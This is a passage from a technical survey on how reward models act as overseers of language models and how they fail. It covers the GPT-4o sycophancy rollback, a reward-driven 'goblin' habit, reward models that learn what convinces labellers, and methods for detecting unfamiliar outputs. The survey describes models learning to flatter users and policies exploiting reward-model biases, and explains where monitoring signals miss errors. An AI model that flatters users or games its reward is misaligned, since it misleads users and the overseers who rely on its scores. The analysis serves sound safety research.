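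The A/B test was a weak safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether users were pleased. A model that learned to please users would do well on both. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on user approval or on a test somebody had already thought to write.

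After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

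The account is OpenAI's own, and it presents its explanation of the causes as an early assessment. It doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it's unclear how much the signal contributed to the problem.

### Habits that show only across many outputs

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the source of a habit in OpenAI's models, which kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a labeller would have no reason to mark it down. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI counted the word only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check.

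The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Investigators then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

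Developers applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but the habit also spread to ordinary responses. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs containing the words later became training examples for other purposes. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool. The article refers to a "reward signal" but doesn't specify whether this was a learned reward model or something else, such as a language model following a written rubric.

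A reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect a change in how often a habit appears, however accurate its labels are. Its average score may even improve, because the habit spread by earning reward. The company would have to choose what to count and compare large samples of old and new responses. If 50% of its old summaries took the poster's side and 56% of the new ones did, a sample of 2,000 from each period would be enough to reveal the change, although every summary might look reasonable.

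OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without the creature words is also a useful way to check a reward model before using it to train a policy. The company could take pairs of equally accurate summaries that differ in length, tone or flattery, and see which one the reward model scores higher. This would take little human work and could reveal a bias before a policy learns to exploit it.

### Tasks too hard for the labellers

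When people can't judge a task reliably, developers can train a reward model on easier cases and hope it judges the hard ones correctly. Harder questions lower the model's accuracy, as does a change of language, but the wording of a hard question can look ordinary.

There is reason for optimism because a reward model gets much of its knowledge from the language model its developers start with. The labels may only need to train it to apply that knowledge to the right question. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were better at mathematics than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The choice of preference data made no clear difference, though it should have mattered more if the labels had supplied the mathematical ability.

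Sun and colleagues provide a partial test with agents. They trained reward models called OS-Shepherd on nearly 100,000 judgements, keeping only runs on which almost all of several strong judges agreed. The larger model caught 60.1% of the failures in the hard set, compared with 17.2% for GPT-4o, and cost a thirtieth to a sixtieth as much as the frontier judges. Training on clear cases apparently helped with unclear ones, but part of the gain came from a second stage of training aimed at false claims of success. Accuracy still fell from 85.6% on all runs to 62.7% on the hard ones.

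The main objection is that a reward model can agree with people and still be wrong. On easy cases, labelling responses by whether they are correct gives the same labels as labelling them by whether they look correct to a labeller, so the training data can't determine which of the two standards the reward model learns. The standards give different labels only on hard cases, where nobody has reliable labels.

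Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this problem in *Generalization Analogies*. In each of 69 tests, they trained a reward model on one kind of example and evaluated it on another. By default, the reward models favoured personas that resembled ordinary internet text instead of learning to judge whether a response followed instructions. Methods that used the network's internal representations generalised better, but still often failed to distinguish instruction-following from behaviours that accompanied it in training.

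*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do research. It acknowledges that models already perform well at some tasks without a clear answer key, such as writing, but argues that developers who can't evaluate a hard task can't confirm that good performance on an easier one has carried over. It therefore recommends finding better ways to evaluate the hard task.

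The May 2026 experiments by Ye and Benton cover only tasks that an expert can still judge. In the story-writing task, a reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores stopped being a useful guide within 200 training steps of every update, while one trained on the full critiques remained much more reliable. Critiques may help a reward model learn why the expert preferred a response, which scores alone don't show.

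They also measured agreement directly, as the correlation between the reward model's scores and the expert's for responses to the same prompt. Training usually went better when agreement was higher, but the policy sometimes got worse in the expert's opinion even when the correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation precisely took on the order of 1,000 expert judgements. Because the experiments used the expert's opinion to define success, they can't show what happens when the expert is wrong.

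For some outputs, the right goal for a reward model is to agree with the reader's preferences. If a reader likes short summaries, a reward model that predicts this is correct by definition. Predicting such preferences is still difficult. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject area at predicting which response suited a particular user.

For questions with a right answer, the company needs at least a few labels from someone who knows more than its usual labellers. It could ask a tenancy lawyer and its usual labellers to judge the same 100 pairs of summaries, each pair differing on a point of law. Suppose the labellers get 40 wrong. The company can then run those 40 pairs through a reward model trained on other labels from the same labellers. If the model scores the lawyer's choice higher on most of them, it has learned something better than the labellers'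 opinions, but if it scores the labellers' choice higher on 35, it has learned what convinces them.

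## Detecting unfamiliar outputs from reward scores

If the reward model gives a high score to the German summary with the false claim about the rent, the company needs another way to catch the error. The simplest methods use only the scores that reward models already produce. A company that pays for access to another firm's reward model may have only these scores, and not see the model's internal representations or training data. Low confidence, a measure called energy, and disagreement among several reward models can all indicate that an output is unfamiliar. Developers who control the reward model can also replace its last layer with one that estimates uncertainty.

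### Confidence and calibration

A reward model's confidence in a pair of responses is the probability it assigns to the higher-scoring one being preferred. Scores of 2.1 and 0.9 give a confidence of 77%. A simple alarm flags every pair with a confidence close to 50%. This measure can't be applied to a single response because it requires a comparison.

This alarm works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. Researchers usually check this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose a reward model's confidence is 90% on 60 pairs, of which it gets 48 right (80%), and 60% on another 40 pairs, of which it gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6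 points.

A reward model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help detect errors. If it gave every pair a confidence of 72% and was right 72% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of methods for recalibrating language models that act as judges, treats ECE as a secondary measure for this reason. It relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), and warns that ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins.

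Training can greatly improve a reward model's calibration on a standard benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training the model to assign probabilities to ordered grades reduced the error to 10.6%, and a further refinement reduced it to 5.2%. To use a reward model as an overseer, we also need to know how its calibration changes when the outputs change.

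### A test with translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues provide the baseline study. They tested one reward model, which the open-source project OpenAssistant had built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model by current standards. The test data were pairs of English summaries that people had compared. A translation program put the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and the results below are averages over the three languages:

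| Post (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so average confidence was at most 87% for the English pairs and 86% for the pairs with translated summaries. If the reward model was overconfident at every confidence level, these limits are the actual averages. Translating the summaries would then have reduced accuracy by nearly 7 points and confidence by only about one. Translating the posts hardly changed accuracy, but average confidence was at most 81%, so confidence seems to have fallen more than it did with translated summaries.

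LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text to control how unfamiliar it was. Each word had a set chance of being deleted, being replaced by a random word or having one inserted beside it. At 25%, one post's question about whether "this relationship can be fixed" became a question about a "juryman vasty relationship". They repeated each experiment with ten sets of random changes.

When the summaries were lightly scrambled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was badly overconfident. Heavy scrambling sharply lowered confidence as well as accuracy, and calibration became better than for normal English. Scrambling the posts had little effect on calibration. Even when the posts were completely random, accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues had expected, which suggests that the reward model's scores depended little on the posts.

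The confidence signal makes a poor alarm because it works best on gibberish, which anyone can recognise, and worst on text that is slightly unusual. The results for the translations resembled those for text with about 15% of its words scrambled. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model had learned from many languages before it was trained to judge summaries, so it may represent a German summary in much the same way as an English one.

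The study covers only one reward model and one task, and LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real change in data. It's also unclear whether the original human preference still holds when most of the words are random. No replication on current reward models seems to have been published.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a reward model's choices with those of a "gold" model treated as correct. The reward model's accuracy fell to 58.1% on pairs of responses containing words that were improbable given the preference data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. Standard recalibration methods did poorly on competition problems unlike those used for calibration, though the paper's proposed method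 did better.

Developers sometimes recalibrate by giving more weight to old labeled examples that resemble the new data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains that this works only if the old data covers the new kind of output. For example, a company that has never had a German summary judged can't use this method to recalibrate for German summaries.

### The energy score

The energy score comes from image classification. A classifier gives an image one score for each category, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, objected that the highest probability is a poor alarm because it can be close to 100% for an image unlike anything in the training data. They proposed using the scores before softmax:

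energy = −ln(e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … )

High scores give low energy, which should indicate a familiar image. In one example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned 100% confidence to its label for a familiar photograph and 99% to its label for a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

Across six sets of unfamiliar images, energy had an average FPR@95 of 33.0%, compared with 51.0% for confidence. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar examples that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The average AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar example is scored as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, was only slightly higher for energy, at 91.9% compared with 90.9%. Confidence had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

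LeVine and colleagues applied the same formula to reward models, treating the two responses in a pair as if they were two categories. On the translated summaries, the results were much weaker than for images:

| Post | Summaries | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Translated | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | English | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 77.1% | 60.2% |

An alarm that performed as in the top row would miss about 715 of every 1,000 pairs of translated summaries and falsely flag 50 of every 1,000 English pairs. The figures for individual languages are similar, but the FPR@95 figures for translated posts average 68.8% instead of 71.5%, so one of them is probably a misprint. Detection improved as LeVine and colleagues scrambled more of the words, and energy worked better than confidence on scrambled text.

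### What energy measures in a reward model

Energy has a more basic problem when it comes from a reward model, as a few pairs of scores show:

| Scores | Gap | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 88% | −3.13 |
| −2 and −4 | 2 | 88% | 1.87 |
| 13 and 11 | 2 | 88% | −13.13 |

The pair with scores of −2 and −4 has the highest energy and so looks the least familiar, but it differs from the others only in having lower scores. An unfamiliar pair with scores of 13 and 11 would look extremely familiar.

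The formula explains why. If m is the average of the two scores and g is the gap between them, then

energy = −m − ln(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2))

Confidence depends only on g, while energy also depends on m, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain. Two reward models that make identical predictions can therefore flag completely different prompts as unfamiliar when scored by energy. These conclusions follow from the formulas, and LeVine and colleagues didn't test them.

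Adding a constant to all of an image classifier's scores also leaves its probabilities unchanged. But the score for "dog" rises as a picture looks more like the dogs in the training data, so a low score for every category is a reasonable sign of an unfamiliar image. A reward model's score rises as a response gets better, so if both responses score low, they may just be bad rather than unfamiliar.

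When there is only one response to monitor, the formula has a single term, so the energy is the score with its sign reversed. An alarm based on the energy would flag the lowest-scoring summaries, which the company could already have found from the scores. It would never flag the false German summary if that summary scored well.

The 73% AUROC therefore probably reflects lower scores for the translated summaries. Machine translation can introduce mistakes, and scrambling makes a summary worse, so both tests used unfamiliar text that was also likely to be bad. A good test for an overseer would include fluent German summaries, some accurate and some false, and would check detection separately for the summaries that scored high.

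Training a reward model to detect unfamiliar outputs could worsen this confusion between unfamiliar and bad ones. Liu, Owens and colleagues retrained their image classifier to give high energy to a large collection of miscellaneous pictures, which reduced the average FPR@95 from 33.0% to 3.3%. Retraining a reward model the same way on German summaries would lower their scores, since high energy requires low scores. The false German summary would rightly score low, but so would the correct one.

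### Using energy to decide when to ask for feedback

In *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025) use an energy-based score during training to find responses that the reward model may be misjudging because they are unfamiliar. They then get feedback on these responses from a more reliable judge and use it to update both the policy and the reward model. They report that the policy improved on standard tests and that the reward model improved on RewardBench.

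Updating the reward model as the policy changes is sensible, but better benchmark results don't show that using energy to choose responses helped find the reward model's mistakes. New labels on the policy's latest responses could improve the results regardless of how those responses were chosen, so the relevant comparison is with labeling the same number of responses chosen at random.

If the energy comes directly from the reward scores, the method also misses bad responses with high scores, which are usually the more harmful errors for an overseer. These responses have low energy, so they are not checked. Low-scoring responses have high energy and do get checked, which could recover good responses that the reward model scored too low.

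### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensembles of reward models offer a different way to detect unfamiliar outputs. If the models give a German summary conflicting scores, that suggests the English labels they were trained on don't determine how to judge it. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses disagreement among three small Qwen reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, as a stand-in for unfamiliarity.

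Suppose the company trains four reward models and gives each of them an English pair and a German pair, with one correct and one false summary in each:

| | English: correct, false | Gap | German: correct, false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.1, 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Model 2 | 7.2, 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.4, 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Model 3 | −3.0, −4.1 | 1.1 | 1.4, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Model 4 | 0.4, −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.0, 2.0 | −2.0 |

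The models predict a 75–80% preference for the correct summary in the English pair, but their predictions for the German pair range from 12% to 83%. An alarm should flag the German pair.

An alarm based on the raw scores would do the opposite, because the four scores for the correct English summary have a standard deviation of 4.25, against 0.84 for the correct German one. The English scores vary more because the free constant differs from model to model, not because the models disagree about the summaries.

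The company can fix this by subtracting each model's average for a pair from both scores in that pair, which puts the models' scores on a common zero. The correct English summary then gets 0.60, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.06. All four models happened to have the same average for the German pair, so the German summary's standard deviation stays at 0.84 and the alarm now correctly flags it.

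*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, trains the models to share a common zero. Like PerSPL, it adds a penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards zero, which the paper describes as a crucial step that developers often overlook. But the penalty acts only on training pairs, so the models may not share a zero on German posts if all the training posts were English. If the company has two responses to compare, it can avoid the problem by measuring how much the gap between their scores varies across the models. For a single response, it could have every model score the same reference response and subtract that score.

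*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the free constant as a reason not to use ensembles of ordinary reward models at all.

### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Many ensembles, like Duan and colleagues', are sets of heads on one shared network. Melikidze and colleagues built theirs this way, on a frozen language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did the same with Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only 20,480 parameters across all the heads. The heads gave different scores to the same responses from RewardBench, even though their training was identical.

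Disagreement among the heads is useful only if it is larger where they are wrong, but Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error. The heads share a network, which helps explain how they can all be wrong without disagreeing.

Suppose the network represents each summary by two numbers, one for fluency and one that is 0 for English and 1 for German. Each head multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds the results. People prefer fluent summaries in the English training data, so all the heads learn similar weights for fluency. The second number is always 0 in that data, so each head's weight for German stays near its random starting value. If the four heads' weights for German are 0.9, −1.1, 0.3 and −0.6, the heads will disagree about a German summary, and the alarm will work.

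This can fail in at least three ways:

- The network may represent German and English alike, as LeVine and colleagues suspect of their model. The second number is then close to zero for both, and the heads agree about German summaries whether or not they judge them correctly.
- Training may shrink weights that the data doesn't determine. Developers commonly penalise large weights, which would push all four weights for German towards zero. *RewardUQ* instead penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting point, so that the heads stay different.
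- The network may not represent the fault. If two German summaries differ only in whether the flatmate has paid, and the network gives them the same two numbers, every head must give them the same score.

The heads also share any bias in the labels, so if labellers preferred fluent false summaries, all the heads will give a high score to a fluent false summary in German.

Fine-tuning complete copies of one pretrained model lets the ensemble members differ more, but they still start from the same representation and are trained on much the same labels. Members built on different language models, with labels from different people, would be less likely to make the same mistake. Building them costs more, and *RewardUQ* doesn't compare this approach with the cheaper methods.

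### Bayesian output layers

A Bayesian output layer lets developers estimate a reward model's uncertainty without training several models. The layer has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The range is narrow where the training data determines the weight and wide where it doesn't. Developers usually find this range with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights. The curve is narrow if a small change in a weight would greatly increase the loss.

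For a linear layer, the uncertainty about a score has the same form as in G-optimal design:

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here z represents one output instead of the difference between two, and H again grows with each training pair. In the simple version that *RewardUQ* uses, each pair adds ddᵀ to H, where d is the difference between the representations of its two responses. H starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, which represents the uncertainty before any training.

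Suppose again that a representation has two numbers, one for fluency and one for German, and that the two summaries in each of 100 training pairs differ by 1 in fluency and not at all in German. If H starts as the identity matrix, its entry for fluency rises to 101 and its entry for German stays at 1. An output with 1 for fluency and 0 for German then has an uncertainty of 1/√101, or about 0.10. An output with 0 for fluency and 1 for German has an uncertainty of 1, about ten times as high.

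The free constant is a problem here too. Anything that both summaries of a post share, such as its topic, cancels out of d. Even after 10,000 pairs about rent disputes, H may have gained nothing in the direction that represents rent, so the formula can still give a high uncertainty to an ordinary summary about rent. The formula therefore implies that an alarm should use the difference between two responses instead of z.

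*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extended the approach beyond the last layer, using the Laplace approximation on LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights trained while the original network stays unchanged. Each score then comes with a bell curve, which was meant to correct overconfidence about unfamiliar responses.

*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian linear layer with three other methods: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and dropout, which measures how much the score varies when random parts of the network are switched off. It used three training datasets and language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but tested the methods that need more compute only up to 4 billion. Each method gave every score an upper and lower bound, and a prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two responses didn't overlap. The overall measure rose with confident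 correct predictions on RewardBench and fell with confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice between these methods. Both use a fixed representation, and both did much better with a representation from a Skywork reward model than with one from a general-purpose Qwen model. The gains from using a larger model shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence.

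The comparison suggests that a company should start from an existing reward model before choosing how to estimate uncertainty. It doesn't show which method best detects unfamiliar outputs, because it measured accuracy and calibration on RewardBench, not how well the uncertainty estimates separated familiar outputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Distance-aware output layers

Other output layers are designed so that uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. A well-known example is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes its two parts. Spectral normalisation limits how much the network's layers can stretch their inputs, which helps keep unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones in the internal representation. The last layer is replaced by a Gaussian process, a statistical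 model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. According to the overview, SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs as well as an ensemble does, using about the computing resources of one model.

Xu, Lu and colleagues applied it to preferences. They avoided the free constant by training a model that takes both responses as input and directly predicts the gap between them. Such a model has no separate scores to shift, but it can't score a single response. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 6,766 human preference pairs.

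The layer turns the representation of a pair into 4,096 cosine values, φ, using fixed random weights. Pairs that are close together get similar values, and pairs that are far apart get largely unrelated ones. After training, the developers run through the data once more to build a matrix Σ, which records how well the training pairs cover each direction. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

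where λ is a scaling factor that they set to 10. The value is close to 1 for well-covered pairs and rises for others. The model then divides the predicted gap by u, so a gap of 3 gives a 95% preference when u is 1 but only 88% when u is 1.5.

Adding this layer lowered accuracy by less than one point. Average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which the model had not trained on, than on data from the training source. Accuracy was also lower on pairs with higher uncertainty. Xu, Lu and colleagues don't report an AUROC, so their results can't be compared directly with those of LeVine and colleagues.

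A practical test gives a better idea of how useful the uncertainty is. They sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and compared this with sending the same number of random pairs. Accuracy on RM-Bench changed as follows:

| Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
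| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

When 44.1% of the pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1, choosing them by uncertainty gained 69% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1 could provide, while choosing them at random gained 45%. Uncertainty therefore helps identify where the reward model is wrong, but it misses many errors. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style tends to favour the wrong response, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sending pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at the same uncertainty threshold raised accuracy to 65.3%, still well below the 78.9% that DeepSeek-R1 achieved on its own. Some of the remaining errors were probably on pairs that looked familiar to the reward model.

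This version of SNGP may also preserve distances between inputs poorly, because Xu, Lu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation only to the network's final block. Earlier layers could still represent unfamiliar text much like familiar text. According to the 2026 overview, another weakness is that SNGP trains only one network. An ensemble can sometimes show that another network might have fitted the same labels with a different rule, but SNGP can't.

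Nobody seems to have repeated the translation test with Bayesian or distance-aware layers. The two benchmarks that Xu, Lu and colleagues used differ from the training data in source and difficulty, whereas a German summary differs in language.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Unlike the other methods, conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee about how often the true value lies within a stated range. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use it to give every score an interval. They train a reward model on absolute ratings, which fix the zero point of the scale, and have it predict several points in the distribution of likely ratings instead of a single score. They then use a separate set of rated responses to decide how wide the intervals need to be.

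With 199 such responses and a target of 90%, the procedure measures how far each response's interval would have to widen to include its actual rating. It sorts these 199 amounts from smallest to largest and widens the interval for each new response by the 180th. A new response's true rating then has at least a 90% chance of falling within its interval.

The guarantee requires the new response to be exchangeable with the 199, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them. A German summary isn't exchangeable with English ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Its interval might be wide or narrow, because the network has to predict the width for a kind of text it wasn't trained on ratings of.

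Even when the condition holds, the basic guarantee is an average over all responses. Suppose the company rates a random sample of its real traffic, and 20 of the next 1,000 summaries are in German. A 90% target allows about 100 intervals to miss, so all 20 German intervals could miss without violating it. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it holds only as the set of rated responses becomes very large. It also requires the predicted distributions to be accurate already, which the company still needs to check for unfamiliar outputs.

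## Detecting unfamiliar outputs from internal features and separate detectors

A scalar reward model represents each summary as thousands of numbers, then reduces them to a single score. An English and a German summary can have the same score and still differ in many of those numbers. Developers who can access the numbers, or who represent the text with a separate network, can build a detector for unfamiliar outputs that doesn't depend on the score.

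### What the score leaves out

Suppose again that the internal representation has only two numbers, one for fluency and one for German, and that the last layer gives them weights of 2 and 0. A fluent English summary, represented as (1, 0), and an equally fluent German one, (1, 1), both score 2. The second number distinguishes the German summary from the English one but has no effect on the score. A representation of 4,096 numbers can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

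This helps only if the network represents the difference. If it represents German and English summaries in much the same way, as LeVine and colleagues suspect of theirs, its internal features won't reveal the change of language either. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report that pretrained models tend to group texts by domain, but fine-tuning for a task breaks up these groups, and unfamiliar texts can end up in the gaps. A general-purpose network's features may therefore be better for detecting unfamiliar text than the reward model's own, but they can't show which differences affect the reward model's judgement.

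### Distance from the training data

The simplest feature-based detector measures how far a new output is from the outputs that people have judged. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how the familiar outputs normally vary:

1. Developers run the network on the judged outputs and record the representation z of each.
2. They compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
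3. For a new output they compute D = √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)).
4. They flag the output if D is larger than it is for, say, 95% of familiar outputs held back for testing.

Suppose the two numbers are a summary's length and its number of facts, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.9, since longer summaries usually contain more facts.

| New summary | Length | Facts | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
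|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long, with many facts | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Fairly long, with few facts | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The padded summary is closer to the mean in straight-line distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is more than twice as large because it breaks the usual pattern. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two measures on 10,000 harmless and 2,000 toxic texts and found an AUROC of 94.4% with Mahalanobis distance and 73.3% with straight-line distance.

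The formula resembles the one for a Bayesian output layer, but Σ describes the outputs themselves rather than the differences within pairs. With this formula, thousands of judged summaries about rent do make rent a familiar topic.

A mean and a covariance describe a single cloud of points, but real data may form several. If half of the judged summaries concern rent and lie near (−3, 0), and the other half concern noise and lie near (3, 0), a summary at (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though nothing like it is in the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector would catch it, because it measures the distance to the closest judged output (or, commonly, the tenth closest) and flags the new one if that distance is unusually large. Here the closest judged summary would be about 3 units away, while summaries within a cluster might be 0.2 apart. The detector can also flag acceptable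 summaries on a rare topic, since their neighbours are distant too.

In many dimensions, a text can also be suspiciously close to the mean. Ganguly and colleagues found that 10,000 harmless texts, each represented by 1,024 numbers, lay almost entirely in a thin shell around their mean. If the numbers were independent and each had a variance of 1, 90% of the texts would be between about 31 and 33 from the mean. A text at a distance of 10 would be extremely unusual, but the alarm described above would rate it as very familiar. Adding a lower limit on distance would fix this.

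### Learning only what acceptable text looks like

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector called T3 on the principle that a system should learn what acceptable text looks like instead of trying to list every kind of harm, so they trained it without any harmful examples. They collected about 40,000 harmless English prompts from three public instruction datasets and represented each one with three general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. For each new text and each embedding model, T3 computes four nearest-neighbour measures, such as how many of the reference texts' neighbourhoods contain the new text. It then checks whether the resulting 12 numbers are normal for harmless text.

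The results below are for the one-class support vector machine, the version that draws a boundary around the familiar examples. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, which is the reverse of the usual FPR@95.

| Source of the harmful text | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 99.4% | 2.0% |
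| Civil Comments, toxic web comments | 96.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 95.8% | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench, attempts to bypass safety training | 86.2% | 45.4% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 81.0% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 60.8% | 87.6% |
| XSTest, requests that resemble harmless ones | 58.0% | 87.6% |

T3 did very well on offensive posts but little better than chance on the last two rows. On four of the study's six attack benchmarks, at least one ordinary safety classifier had a higher AUROC than either version of T3. Some older OOD detectors, adapted to the same data, did far worse than chance. One had an AUROC of 14% on MaliciousInstruct, another attack benchmark, so it usually ranked a harmful prompt as more familiar than a harmless one.

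Even the high figures may overstate how well T3 detects harm. The harmful texts came from each benchmark and the harmless ones from the instruction datasets, so T3 could have told them apart by style. An angry web comment differs in style from a request for a recipe, whether or not the comment is toxic. T3's AUROC was also 97.7–98.2% on toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the harmless prompts were in English, so T3 may have detected a Japanese prompt by its language rather than its toxicity. Flagging text for its style or language would suit the company, but not a developer who wants to block only harmful text.

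The most relevant test for reward models used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, treating the responses people preferred as familiar and the ones they rejected as unfamiliar. Every method had an AUROC of about 50%, which is chance level. The two responses in a pair may differ by a single word, and some of the preferred ones contain profanity. A detector of this kind can't replace the reward model, because knowing what preferred responses look like isn't enough to tell which of two similar responses is better.

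T3 needs little data and little extra computation. Its AUROC reached about 90% with 1,000 harmless examples, the same as the number of judged summaries the company has. Checking text every 20 tokens as a language model wrote it added at most 6% to the running time.

### Imitating a fixed network

Another kind of detector measures how badly one network predicts another's output. In random network distillation, developers give one network random weights and leave it untrained, then train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the first network's outputs on familiar text. The predictor isn't trained on unfamiliar text, so its error should be larger there.

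Suppose the fixed network computes 3 × fluency − 2 × German. Trained on English summaries, where the German number is always 0, the predictor learns the 3 but leaves its own weight for German near its starting value, say 0.5:

| Summary | Fluency, German | Fixed network | Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| German | 1, 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.25 |

The method needs no labels, and the fixed network's outputs don't need to mean anything. It comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent gets a reward when the error is high, which encourages it to explore places it hasn't seen.

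Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reversed this idea to make best-of-n sampling safer. As n grows, best-of-n picks more overrated responses, which they attribute to text unlike the reward model's training data. Their method, caution, subtracts the prediction error from the reward:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

The predictor imitates a hidden layer of the reward model rather than a random network. Computing its prediction error takes about as much work as computing the reward. A larger λ penalises unfamiliar responses more heavily.

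To train the predictor, Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, answer the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They used the answers whether or not they were correct, so the training needed prompts but no labels. They then sampled up to 512 answers to each test problem and selected one with a reward model from OpenAssistant, the project behind the model that LeVine and colleagues tested. An answer counted as a success if its final result was correct. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

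| Test problems | Reward alone | Reward minus error | Lowest error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, like the predictor's training data | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
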